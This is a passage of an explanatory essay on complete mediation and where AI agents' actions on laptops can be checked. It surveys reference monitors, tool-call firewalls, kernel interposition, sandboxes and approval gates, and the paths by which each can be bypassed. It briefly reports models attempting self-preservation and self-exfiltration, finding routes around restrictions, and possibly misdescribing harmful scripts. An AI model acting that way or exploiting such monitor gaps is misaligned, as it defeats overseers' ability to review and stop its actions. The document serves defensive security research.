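# Complete mediation as a requirement for controlling AI agents on endpoints

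## AI agents, endpoints and the idea of a reference monitor

Complete mediation is the computer security requirement that every attempt by a program to use a protected resource, such as a file or a network connection, must pass a check that cannot be bypassed. Two other requirements usually accompany it: the component that does the checking must resist tampering, and it must be simple enough for people to analyse and show to be correct. A panel working for the US Air Force set out all three in 1972, with large shared computers in mind. They are now relevant to AI agents, systems in which an AI model chooses actions and software carries them out. Anyone who wants to review an agent's actions, or stop one of them, needs a place where those actions appear. Such a place is fairly easy to picture on a company's own servers but harder on a laptop that belongs to somebody else, and many agents now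 run on laptops.

### A coding agent on a laptop

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent consists of a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text, and cannot open a file by itself. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that turns its output into actions on files, programs and networks. The harness sends the model the programmer's instruction and a list of available operations: read a file, change a file, run a command. The model's reply contains a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to perform one of these operations, such as running the project's tests. The harness runs them and sends back the output, including any error messages. The model's next tool calls may be to read the file mentioned in an error message, change a few of its lines, and run the tests again. This loop can repeat a few times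 or several hundred times before the model reports that the job is done.

The laptop is an endpoint, a device at the edge of a network that a person uses. Besides the project, it holds the programmer's mail, saved passwords and perhaps the keys to the employer's servers. A harness commonly runs under the programmer's own account, so its commands can access whatever the programmer can, unless someone has set narrower limits. A single tool call can also set off a lot of activity. For example, a test suite may open hundreds of files, start other programs and download things, although the harness handled only the command that launched it. Any route by which the agent can affect a resource counts as a path, whether or not the designers anticipated it.

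The same job can run in three quite different arrangements.

- **A hosted agent on the developer's servers.** The programmer uses a web page. The model, the harness and the machine on which the commands run all sit in data centres that the agent's developer owns or rents. A copy of the project goes up, and a proposed change comes back.
- **A local harness that calls a hosted model.** The harness runs on the laptop and sends text over the internet to a model on the developer's servers. The model's tool calls come back the same way, and the laptop carries them out.
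- **An agent that runs wholly on the device.** The model runs on the laptop too. Usually it is an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The agent can then work with no connection to the company that trained the model.

Assistants built into the operating system can fall under more than one item on this list. Their models may run on the device, on a server or partly on each. They differ from the others in having access to the machine that ordinary applications lack.

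*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes a sharp rise in the deployment of agents during 2025, and calls the open-source agent OpenClaw and its derivatives the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. It puts open-weight models between 3 and 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists among the difficulties for policymakers that developers cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them.

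### The malicious user and the shared machine

In 1972, the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share a computer that held classified files. When computers served one user at a time, operators could keep a secret job separate by running it alone. Time-sharing ended this separation because many users' programs were in memory together. The Air Force's Electronic Systems Division had a panel of ten specialists study the problem from February to September, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's conclusions.

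The usual defence at the time was a barrier around the computer and its users: locked rooms, encrypted lines, and a rule that every user be cleared for the most secret item on the system. The clearance rule removed the insider threat by definition, but it was expensive. Anderson thought a technical solution might save 20 to 40 per cent of the cost of running the Air Force's computers for classified data.

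A barrier around a system does not stop a malicious user who, as Anderson (1972) explains in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, "already has access to the targeted system". Such a user has an account and may write programs, so he can use the computer itself as a tool for taking over the operating system. Commercial systems offered little resistance because their designers had guarded against accidents but dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic. Testing could not establish that a system was safe, either. Every "tiger team" (a group that attacks a system to test it) known to the panel had succeeded, and Anderson observed that if one failed, the owners would still not know whether their system was secure.

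A coding agent on a laptop is in much the same position as this user. It works under a legitimate account, writes and runs programs, and shares the machine with files unrelated to its task. The comparison holds even if the agent is not hostile, because a mistaken command can do the same damage as a malicious one by the same path.

### Three requirements

The panel's answer was to control each use of each resource, whoever was inside the barrier. It divided a computer system into subjects, such as users and running programs, and objects, such as files, devices and other programs. A table, which Anderson took from a 1972 conference paper by Graham and Denning, has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists what that subject may do to that object. On the programmer's laptop, the row for the test suite might have "read" and "write" under the project folder and nothing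 under the mail folder. The reference monitor is an abstract component that checks every attempt by a program to use a resource against what that program is authorized to do. Anderson used a separate term, the reference validation mechanism, for the actual hardware and software that does this work, and laid down three requirements for it:

1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. It must always be invoked.
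3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson thought the first requirement, that the mechanism be tamper-proof, was obvious, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing. The second is what Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder named complete mediation in 1975. If a designer suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. Without the third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to analyse, nobody can know that it works correctly and that nothing gets past it. In the second volume, Anderson equates "small enough" with being capable of proof.

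The second volume also specifies that "always" means the check "must be applied to all programs including the operating system itself". One would expect the operating system to perform the check, but it also needs checking because user programs get most of their work done by calling on it. A program that isn't allowed to read a file directly can request the file from a system service, and if that service runs unchecked, the user in effect gains the service's permissions. So Anderson wanted the operating system to have only the user's permissions whenever it acts for that user.

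One of Anderson's examples shows how the requirements conflict. The Honeywell 635 computer had a simple reference monitor, a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, to read or write data on a device, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check switched off, which breaks the second requirement. If GCOS III is itself counted as the mechanism, it needs no check, but the mechanism then runs to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, which breaks the third requirement. On the first requirement, Anderson noted only that several attempts to penetrate GCOS III had succeeded. He added that similar criticism applied to every other commercial system. He recommended designing security in from the start, because he saw little chance of adding it to a finished system.

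The concept also assumes that the system has positively identified its users, that communications are secure, that the hardware works, and that somebody physically protects the machine. The last assumption is harder to satisfy for a laptop that its owner takes home than for a computer in a room where the Air Force could post a guard.

### The Orange Book and the trusted computing base

The Department of Defense (1985) quoted the three requirements in an official standard, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually known as the Orange Book. The standard, first published in 1983, graded computer systems in four divisions from D, the lowest, up to A. It had to cover existing commercial products, many of which had no small, separate component that did the checking, so it used a broader term, the trusted computing base, for all the hardware and software that must work correctly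 for a security policy to hold. This base can be small in a system designed around a reference monitor, but in a general-purpose system it may include the entire operating system.

The broader term allowed evaluators to grade a system that fell short of Anderson's third requirement, but falling short still counted against the system. The Department of Defense warned that the more code the trusted computing base contains, the harder it is to be confident that the base meets the requirements in all circumstances. When a manufacturer adds security to an existing product, the base spreads over most of the system, and evaluators must rely mainly on tests. Computer systems are too complex to test exhaustively, so the standard confined such products to its lower classes.

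The term is also useful on the laptop. If the harness enforces the rule that the coding agent may not read the mail folder, the trusted computing base for that rule includes the harness, the operating system underneath, and any other program that can alter either of them. Under the Orange Book's definition, enforcement also depends on administrators entering the right settings.

### The argument about endpoints

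Anderson's panel assumed that a user might be hostile and asked what would keep the system safe anyway. Some AI researchers make the same assumption about the model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines AI control as safeguards that prevent an AI from causing harm even if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Some evidence supports the assumption. Casper and Mindermann report that in controlled experiments, under specific circumstances, models have tried to preserve themselves and to copy themselves out of the systems that held them. They also find that nearly all frontier AI systems already have some form of monitoring and intervention, though with varying rigour, and that many people consider such tools an essential part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. Researchers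 have tested monitors of this kind in experiments on coding agents.

Put together with Anderson's second requirement, this suggests an argument about endpoints:

1. Oversight acts only on actions that reach the overseer.
2. A developer can route all actions of a hosted agent past a check.
3. Local agents, open-weight models and OS-integrated assistants each break that routing.
4. So assurance obtained for hosted agents does not carry over to endpoints.

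The overseer in (1) can be a person, a simple program or another AI model. It may be able to block an action if it is told about the action beforehand, but if it gets a log afterwards instead, it can only review the action and perhaps undo it.

Premise (2) is about what a developer can do, so it can be true even if many developers don't do it. The check has to cover all of a hosted agent's actions, because covering only most of them would leave the agent in the same position as GCOS III, which had a mechanism that worked when invoked but could be avoided.

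Premise (3) combines three claims, and one of them could be false while the others are true. With a local harness, the tool calls still originate on the developer's servers, but the actions take place on a machine that the developer does not run. With an open-weight model on the user's own hardware, the developer may not know that the agent exists. An OS-integrated assistant may be part of the software layer that would otherwise do the checking, which is a different problem and similar to the one Anderson had with operating systems.

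The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the assurance for hosted agents came from the routing. If a developer's confidence rested on the model's good behaviour instead, moving the agent to a different machine might matter much less. The conclusion is only that assurance does not carry over from one setting to another. Someone could accept it and still think that an endpoint can have its own assurance, from a check placed elsewhere and perhaps controlled by someone other than the developer.

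## What complete mediation means

The argument about endpoints depends on whether a developer can route all of an agent's actions through a check, so it matters what "all" covers. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder considered it the main foundation of a protection system if designers apply it systematically, and they added several warnings about what that involves.

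### Identity, memory and maintenance

Saltzer and Schroeder describe a wall around each protected object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard must know who may enter, and visitors need a reliable way to prove who they are, so they also require a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request. This is already hard on a laptop when the agent and the programmer use the same account, because an operating system that identifies requests by account cannot tell theirs apart.

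Checking every access takes time, which a system can save by checking once and remembering the answer. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be sceptical of this, because a remembered answer stays in force after someone's authority has changed, unless the system updates it. A similar problem can arise with a coding agent. Suppose the programmer approves the command that runs the tests, and the harness remembers the approval. If the tests later change, the agent can still run them under the old approval, even though nobody has approved the new code.

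One remedy is to make each permission narrow and check it again at the moment of use. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies such a permission, the execution grant, which covers one exact action with every detail filled in and works only once. If the policy, the supporting evidence or the action itself changes before the agent uses the grant, the grant is void. The final check and the action must also happen as a single indivisible step, since conditions could change between them. In each of 100 trials of the paper's reference software, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant succeeded.

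Saltzer and Schroeder apply the principle to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. If a monitor loads a few seconds after the harness, it checks nothing during those seconds, and a repair mode that leaves out the monitor has no checking at all. In 1975 a computer centre's staff managed these periods, but on a laptop the owner usually installs updates and restores backups.

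Saltzer and Schroeder saw their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. If a design breaks one, someone should review it and either deal with the problem or establish that it is unimportant. An unchecked path may therefore be harmless, but someone has to find it before they can judge that.

### Mediation as a graph

A graph makes the requirement more precise. Its nodes are the agent, the resources and any programs in between. An edge runs from one node to another if the first can act on the second or get it to do something. A path is any route along the edges from the agent to a resource. Mediation is complete for a resource if every path to it includes at least one edge where a monitor checks the requests.

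An equivalent test is to remove the checked edges and see whether the agent can still reach the resource. Let *V* be the nodes, *E* the edges and *C* the checked edges. Mediation of resource *r* is complete for agent *a* exactly when the graph (*V*, *E* \ *C*) has no path from *a* to *r*. Graph theorists call *C* a cut if removing it separates *a* from *r*.

Take the programmer's file of saved passwords. The agent has a file tool and a shell, which is a program that runs typed commands. From the shell it can start a helper program, such as the one that runs the tests. This gives three paths:

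- agent → file tool → password file
- agent → shell → password file
- agent → shell → helper program → password file

Suppose the harness checks every request to the file tool and refuses any that names the password file. If we remove the edge from the agent to the file tool, two paths to the password file remain. Mediation of the password file is therefore incomplete, even if the check works perfectly and its log fully records what the file tool did, because the agent needs only one open path.

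A monitor between the agent and the shell would be on both of the remaining paths, but it would receive commands such as "run the tests", which doesn't mention the password file. The principle requires a check on access to the object, so a marked edge should count only if the monitor can tell which resource is being accessed. The developer could instead put a check on each edge that ends at the file, but would then need another for every new helper. It is simpler to use a chokepoint, a place that every path to the resource must pass through. All three programs have to open the file through the operating system, so a check there would cover them all.

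The definition works only if the graph is right. One reason it may not be is that it has to include edges nobody intended. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that design errors can create unwanted access paths that go unnoticed in normal use, because normal users don't try improper access. Months of trouble-free work with a coding agent are therefore weak evidence that the graph is complete. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended inspecting the protection software line by line, which is feasible only if the software is small.

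The other reason is that edges can change. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could read a file, Saltzer and Schroeder would ask whether O'Hara has permission now, then whether O'Hara can change the list of people with permission, then whether O'Hara can change who controls that list, and so on. The harness's own settings are also a resource, and an agent that can write to them can add edges to the graph.

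### Seeing, stopping and deciding

Mediation means the monitor sees the action, enforcement means it can stop the action, and judgement means it decides well which actions to stop. A system can have any one of these without being good at the others.

A log that someone reads afterwards is mediation without enforcement. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get the papers but the damage will show. They noted that computer systems rarely relied on this approach, because a clever attacker can undo the damage, including the record of the break-in. A decision without enforcement is no better, since, as Wu and colleagues observe, a verdict of "allow" does not by itself make the action depend on it.

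A monitor can check every action and still make wrong decisions. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gateway for agents' tool calls inside the kernel, the most privileged part of an operating system. MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. One layer of the gateway uses a language model to estimate whether a call is dangerous. Son tested the gateway on 101 calls, having labelled 37 as dangerous and 64 as harmless. It let through 7 of the dangerous calls and blocked 9 of the harmless ones. When Son switched off the language-model layer, the gateway stopped only 10 of the 37 dangerous calls, although every call still passed through it.

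When the gateway's model classifies a call as dangerous with 70 to 90 per cent confidence, the gateway also lets the call proceed and only logs a warning, because Son wanted fewer false alarms. The gateway checks these calls and could block them, but its policy is to allow them.

Test scores like Son's measure how well the monitor judges the calls that reach it. A better language model would raise these scores, but it would not stop actions that bypass the monitor.

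### An assumption about the installation

Designers of enforcement systems for agents often cite complete mediation, but several acknowledge that they have not established it. In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei (2026) presents the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), which sits between an agent and its tools and examines each call. Chinaei says that ARM achieves all three of Anderson's properties and that there is no path around it under the intended deployment. Chinaei later acknowledges that this depends on somebody routing every tool call through ARM, which is "an operational assumption, not a property that code alone can guarantee".

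Wu and colleagues list "complete mediation of every relevant effect-producing path" among their deployment assumptions. Khan (2026) begins a discussion of limitations in *Stop Means Stop* with "Complete mediation is an assumption, not a guarantee". Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, extends the principle from every access to every step of an agent's loop, with seven points at which the system can intervene. Tallam describes the supporting arguments as structural, not as formal proofs.

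The designer of a monitor generally has to assume complete mediation, because it is a property of a whole installation and the designer cannot know what else is on the machine. This assumption limits what even a very rigorous proof can show. Khan's system, SoundGate, is a separate program that has to release each action before a tool performs it. If every tool waits for that release, then an action that needs approval waits for it, a rejected action never happens, no action happens twice, and nothing happens after a cancellation.

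Khan supported these results with an exhaustive search through 74.8 million states of a model of the gate, and with a machine-checked proof covering any number of runs. All of this work concerns what happens after the tools send their requests to the gate. Whoever installs the gate has to ensure separately that the tools send them.

### Stop controls that do not stop

Khan also tested the controls that developers already use. Agent frameworks, which are libraries for building harnesses, often let a developer require human approval before a sensitive action. Khan examined six open-source frameworks: the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The first five can pause for approval before an action. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after the tool has run, so the reviewer cannot prevent the action.

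All five approval controls had the same gap. A framework may carry out several actions in parallel within one step. If one branch pauses for approval, the framework holds that branch, but an action on a neighbouring branch can still go ahead. In the graph, that action uses an edge the approval check doesn't cover, and it finishes before the framework returns control to anyone who could reject it. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph, and all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause, while none of the 694 actions scheduled for later did.

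These tests used scripted workflows. To find out whether real models would trigger the gap, Khan ran four of them 300 times each on LangGraph. A consequential action took place during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs:

| Model | Runs with an action during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

The models' results differed because some models requested the relevant actions together more often than others. Whenever a model requested them together, the action went ahead during the pause. Stronger models have since appeared, but using one does not fix the framework.

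Khan chose the three tasks most likely to produce this pattern, so the total of 215 does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. On an independent set of customer-service tasks, neither of the two models tested ever combined an action needing approval with a harmless lookup, although GPT-4o sometimes requested two consequential actions at once. Khan's result does show that these frameworks can leave an action unchecked while a person believes everything has stopped.

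In all six frameworks, at least one kind of tool could also complete its action after the framework had reported the run cancelled. When both versions of LangGraph resume a paused step, they repeat it from the beginning, so an action that came before the approval request happens twice. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about recovery covers this sort of problem.

When Khan sent every consequential action through SoundGate, the number of runs with an action during the pause fell from 215 to zero. This is good evidence that the gate works on the actions it receives. But Khan had arranged the connections for the experiment, so the result does not show that a developer would manage to connect every tool.

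### From coding discipline to the kernel

Khan offers several ways to make tools use the gate, and they differ in how much they rely on developers remembering to do something.

| Method | What enforces it | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrap each tool in code that asks the gate first | Developers' discipline | Every wrapped tool | Any tool that a developer forgets |
| Scan the source code for unwrapped calls | Developers who act on the warnings | Direct calls to listed tools | Calls that the program selects as it runs, and the insides of other people's code |
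| Put the tool on a private network containing only the gate | Linux kernel, by routing | All the tool's network traffic | Files, shared memory and local messages between programs |
| Filter the tool's network requests with eBPF, a way to run small checking programs in the kernel | Linux kernel, at each request | Connections and messages to any address except the gate's | Files, shared memory and local messages between programs |
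| Restrict local operations with the kernel features seccomp and Landlock | Linux kernel, at each request | File writes, shared memory and local messages | Any channel the restrictions omit |

The important change is between the second and third rows. With wrappers alone, a tool that the developer forgot to wrap acts unnoticed. The kernel methods make the same tool fail the first time it tries to connect to anything other than the gate, and the developer gets an error message. This matches another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that access should be refused by default. They reasoned that a mistake in a system that grants explicit permission tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas listing exclusions tends to let mistakes allow access that should be refused.

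Khan also tested the kernel methods. A stand-in for a forgotten tool could write a file, open a local connection and create shared memory when nothing restricted it, but could do none of these under the restrictions. The gate records each release on disk before replying. After a crash, it reads the record back before accepting new requests and refuses to repeat any action it had already released. If the gate is not running, a wrapped tool has to refuse to act.

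Even the full set of methods does not restrict reading, because Khan's gate controls only actions that change something and the Landlock restrictions don't cover reads. In the password example, the methods could prevent a confined tool from sending the passwords directly to an outside address, but not from reading them. The kernel methods also work only on Linux, whereas most laptops run Windows or macOS. Khan has not built or tested equivalents for those systems, so a developer would have to rely on wrappers and code scanning or use whatever confinement the system provides.

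### Counting the paths in Governed MCP

Son tried to establish complete mediation through the design of a gateway. A safety library inside the agent's own process is optional in practice, because the agent's code can skip the call to it. So Son put the check in the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system of about 286,000 lines of code. Agents run in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach, and the kernel provides the sandbox with a fixed list of functions.

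The first version of the paper claimed "123 paths, 100% mediated". In July 2026 Son withdrew the claim after a new count found 59 paths, of which the gateway mediates 43. The other 16 are of three quite different kinds:

| Type of path | Mediated | Read-only | Reaches no governed resource | Reaches a resource unchecked | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Functions for sandboxed agents | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
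| Registered MCP tools | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| System calls (direct requests to the kernel) | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 21 |
| Total | 43 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 59 |

Treating 43 out of 59 as 73 per cent coverage overstates how much of the system is exposed. Five of the other 16 reach no resource that the gateway is supposed to govern, so they need no decision from it. Another five only read descriptive information, such as the list of available tools. Saltzer and Schroeder's wording makes no exception for reading, and they counted unauthorized release of information as a security violation in its own right. But exposing a list of tools is minor, and this looks like the kind of departure that a designer can review and accept.

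The remaining six are real gaps. Judging by their names, these system calls store and fetch data and send and receive messages. Son has postponed checks on them to a later stage of the project. Excluding the ten paths that Son considers harmless raises the gateway's coverage to 43 of 49, or 88 per cent, but the same six gaps remain.

Whether they matter for a particular agent depends on where that agent starts in the graph. According to Son, a sandboxed agent cannot make system calls and can leave the sandbox only through the 18 listed functions. If the sandbox holds, mediation is complete for that agent, apart from the read-only functions. Mediation is incomplete for a program that runs outside the sandbox and can make system calls directly.

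Son's count covers only the documented calls, so it would miss a path created by a flaw in the kernel or in the compiler that maintains the sandbox. Son could make the count because the system has a short, fixed list of entry points and its author had the source code. The programmer's laptop has no such list, and every program that the programmer or the agent installs can add new paths.

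## Where on a computer an agent's actions can be checked

The programmer's laptop has no short list of entry points, but the coding agent's actions pass through several layers on the way to a file or a network connection, and anyone who wants to check those actions has to choose a layer. A check close to the model receives a readable description of what the agent is trying to do, but the agent's programs can act in many ways that bypass it. Very little gets past a check close to the hardware, but the information it receives can be hard to interpret.

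### Tool calls

The first event outside the model is the tool call. It names the tool and its target, such as a file to open or the address of a web page. An interceptor between the model and the tool can read the call before the tool runs, and may also have the user's original request.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that attaches itself to the libraries through which the harness communicates with the model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the firewall pauses the agent, extracts all the text from the call's arguments, and compares it with 22 patterns for known kinds of attack, such as a destructive command added to a database query. It then applies the developer's own rules. Finally, it allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for up to five minutes while a person decides.

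AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in the test suite that Yuan and colleagues put together. It also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them ordinary database queries with an "or" condition. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible beside the seconds a model may take to reply. The attacks came from published collections of known techniques, which its patterns are written to match, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it sounds. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the firewall may miss new variants.

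The larger problem is coverage, because AEGIS can check the command that runs the tests but not what the tests then do. It also misses calls that a program makes outside the libraries AEGIS is attached to. Even if every tool call is checked, as the paper's subtitle ("No Tool Call Left Unchecked") claims, most of the agent's activity could still go unchecked.

### System calls and the Janus sandbox

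The three paths to the password file meet at the kernel, where each program normally has to make a system call to open it. Janus, a research sandbox that dates from the 1990s, put its check here. Garfinkel, in *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003), explains what happens when a program under Janus tries to open a file called "foo":

1. The program makes a system call that asks the kernel to open "foo".
2. A small module in the kernel catches the request and puts the program to sleep.
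3. The module notifies a policy program, which runs outside the kernel as ordinary software.
4. The policy program fetches the details of the request and compares them with a list of permitted files and network resources.
5. If the policy allows the request, the kernel carries on as usual. If not, the program gets an error.

A network connection goes through the same steps, with an address instead of a file name. Janus checks access when the program opens the file but not at each later read, so those reads rely on a saved result of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted.

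A system call request contains limited information about the action it would perform. MIT's *System call interposition* (2025), a set of lecture notes on Janus, treats this as the main difficulty. The name "foo" refers to different files depending on the program's current folder, and the number that stands for an open file means nothing without the kernel's table of open files. The request also doesn't include the program's reason for accessing the file.

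Janus kept its own copy of information the kernel already had, and the copy could be wrong. For example, it recorded the type of each network socket (a program's end of a connection) when the program created it. The programmers had overlooked a system call that reassigns sockets, so the record could become out of date. They knew Unix well and other people had read the code, but nobody found the mistake for several years. Janus also worked out separately from the kernel which file a name referred to, and got that wrong too. The fix in both cases was to get the information from the kernel.

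A second class of failure involved indirect access. Janus guarded the obvious system calls for opening and changing files, but a crashing program can leave a file behind, one program can pass an open file to another, and a system service may fetch data that the program could not fetch itself. Garfinkel offers no general fix, only the advice to find every path, direct or indirect.

A request could also change between the check and the use. After Janus approved a file name, another program might change what the name referred to before the kernel acted on it. As a partial fix, the kernel module copied the request's details into the kernel's own memory before the policy program read them, so that no ordinary program could alter them afterwards. The copying code took up about a quarter of the module, which was under 2,000 lines. Files could still move while a request was pending, so Garfinkel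 suggested making programs open files through a trusted helper. Janus also did not support programs with several threads (parts that run at the same time and share memory), which would exclude a lot of modern software.

Attempts to forbid the troublesome operations can leave gaps. Garfinkel describes three such attempts for symbolic links, which are file names that point to other files, and each left some case uncovered.

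Refusing an action can also do harm. Some programs start with administrator rights and then give them up through a system call. If the sandbox refuses that call and the program never checks the result, the program keeps running with full rights. Where possible, Garfinkel preferred to give the program a private copy of a sensitive resource, so that the program works normally but can't reach the original. When the program is an agent, a refusal may also lead the model to try something else. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions.

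### Moving the check into the kernel

*Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) examines the gap between check and use. A wrapper is a check that runs just before or just after a system call. It reads the details of the request from the program's memory, and the kernel then reads them again. If something changes the details in between, the wrapper checks a different request from the one the kernel carries out. Of the 23 wrappers supplied with one toolkit, 16 had at least one flaw of this kind. Two other wrapper systems had similar flaws.

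Some of the flaws affected logging instead of permission, so the log could record a different action from the one that took place. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the log to review an agent's actions.

Wrappers are flawed because they do not coordinate with the kernel. They still appear to meet all three of Anderson's requirements, since they run with the kernel's privileges, sit on the path of every system call and are fairly small. Watson calls this a "deceptively appealing similarity to an idealized reference monitor". Watson's preferred remedy was to build the checks into the kernel, at the points where it has already locked the object and nothing else can change it. Several systems, including Linux, FreeBSD and Mac OS X, had begun to do this. According to MIT, many operating systems now have sandboxing mechanisms in the kernel, partly to avoid the problems Garfinkel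 described. Linux has seccomp and AppArmor, and macOS has Seatbelt.

Interception from outside the kernel is still attractive because it needs no change to the operating system. *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) examines two recent fast methods, zpoline and lazypoline. Both load a library into the program and rewrite the program's instructions so that system calls go to the library first. Both miss the system calls made before the library loads, and even `ls`, a simple command that lists files, makes more than 100 of these. A program can also accidentally leave the library out when it starts another program, as happened in the researchers' own tests. In some circumstances the methods rewrite the wrong bytes and corrupt the program.

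The researchers' replacement, K23, combines a slow method with a fast one. Before deployment, someone runs the program on sample inputs, and K23 records which instructions make system calls. Once the program is deployed, a slow but thorough tracer intercepts its system calls during start-up. The library then takes over and rewrites only the recorded instructions. If any other instruction makes a system call, the kernel sends a signal that triggers the same check. K23 avoids all nine pitfalls that Gómez Moreno and colleagues list, while zpoline avoids four and lazypoline three.

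On server and database workloads, K23 kept about 98 per cent of normal performance, compared with 57 per cent for a method that used the kernel signal every time. These tests used an empty check that approved everything, so a real policy would slow programs down more. K23 works only on Linux with one family of processors, and it sits in the monitored program's own memory, so another mechanism has to protect it. The list of pitfalls leaves out Watson's gap between check and use, which a sandbox built on K23 would still have to deal with. K23 made interception much more complete with a modest slowdown, but the study showed that leading tools still missed calls twenty-two years after Garfinkel's paper.

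### Containers, virtual machines and the network exit

A container gives a group of programs their own view of the system, including their own tree of folders. When an agent in a container opens a file, the kernel looks up the name in that tree. If the mail folder is not in that tree, the request fails without a monitor having to check it. In terms of the graph, the container removes edges instead of checking them, which is the same idea as Garfinkel's private copies. The container adds no checks of its own on what it does include, such as the project folder.

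Programs in an ordinary container use the same kernel as the rest of the machine, so a flaw in that kernel may let a program escape the container. One response is gVisor, which handles the programs' system calls in a substitute kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor for code that Claude runs on the company's servers through the claude.ai website. The code's files last only for the session, and the code cannot reach the user's own computer.

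A virtual machine gives the agent a simulated computer with its own kernel. If the agent opens a file on the simulated disk, that inner kernel handles the request, and the host machine receives at most reads and writes of disk blocks. If the file is in a folder shared with the host, the host receives a request for that file. The host also receives network traffic, but the traffic does not ordinarily identify which program inside the virtual machine sent it. Any limits the host enforces would still apply to an agent that gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine.

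An egress proxy checks network traffic leaving a sandbox. It can't check which files the agent opens, because those requests don't pass through it. The sandbox has no direct route to the internet, so a program's connection request goes to the proxy, which compares the destination with a list and either connects or refuses. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a proxy that runs outside its sandbox, and Anthropic says a request for a new domain normally prompts the user for permission.

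Most web traffic is encrypted, so this sort of proxy can read the destination but not the contents. If the programs in the sandbox accept the proxy's own security certificate, the proxy can decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. Even then, data can leave through an approved domain, as happened with an Anthropic product, and the receiving service must itself check what it does with a request.

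### Meaning and coverage

Suppose an agent reads customer records from a database and then sends an email to an outside address. Each action may be normal on its own, but together they may be a leak. A monitor with access to the tool calls and the user's request has some chance of telling whether they are. The same events may appear in the system calls only as two network connections and some data. Without the user's request, a monitor could also mistake a harmless action for a dangerous one, such as deleting database records when the user asked the agent to clean up test data.

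Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, uses examples like these in a specification for systems that check agents' actions. It compares four places to put the check:

| Placement | What the organisation must control | What the check receives | What it misses | Resistance to bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the agent and its tool servers | The network | Tool names, arguments and earlier calls | Shell commands, local files and direct web requests | High, if all tool traffic has to use the gateway |
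| Library inside the harness | The agent's code | Tool calls, the user's request and the conversation | Any tool that the developer has not connected to the library | Medium |
| Kernel hooks, using eBPF | The host machine | System calls | The purpose of an action, and the contents of encrypted traffic | Very high, unless the kernel has a flaw |
| Hook supplied by the agent's vendor | Only the policy | Whatever the vendor passes on | Whatever the vendor leaves out | Depends on the vendor |

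The ratings are Errico's judgements from the designs, not measurements. A coding agent works mostly with shell commands and local files, so a gateway on the programmer's laptop might leave most of the agent's actions unchecked despite its "high" rating, even if it is impossible to bypass for the few actions that use it.

AARM requires a system to be able to refuse an action that policy normally permits, allow one that it normally forbids, or postpone a decision, depending on what has happened so far. Errico concludes that kernel hooks alone cannot meet this standard and should serve as a backstop behind one of the other placements. The kernel can still enforce absolute rules, such as a ban on a particular folder. This combination seems sensible because the upper layer can make the finer decisions while the kernel limits the damage from actions that bypass that layer, although those actions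 still get only the kernel's cruder check.

A tool call also shows only what the model asked for. It is a good guide to the agent's intent if the model is honest or merely confused, but a misaligned model could describe a harmful script as harmless. This is a reason to check actions at the lower layer as well, even where every tool is properly connected.

### Holding an action until its effects appear

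*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to recover some of the meaning that low-level checks lose, while still checking at a low level. Kairos runs the agent in a small virtual machine and puts the monitor on the host. Everything the agent does to the project folder or the network crosses the boundary between the two, whether it began as a tool call or in a script the agent wrote. The agent needs no modification.

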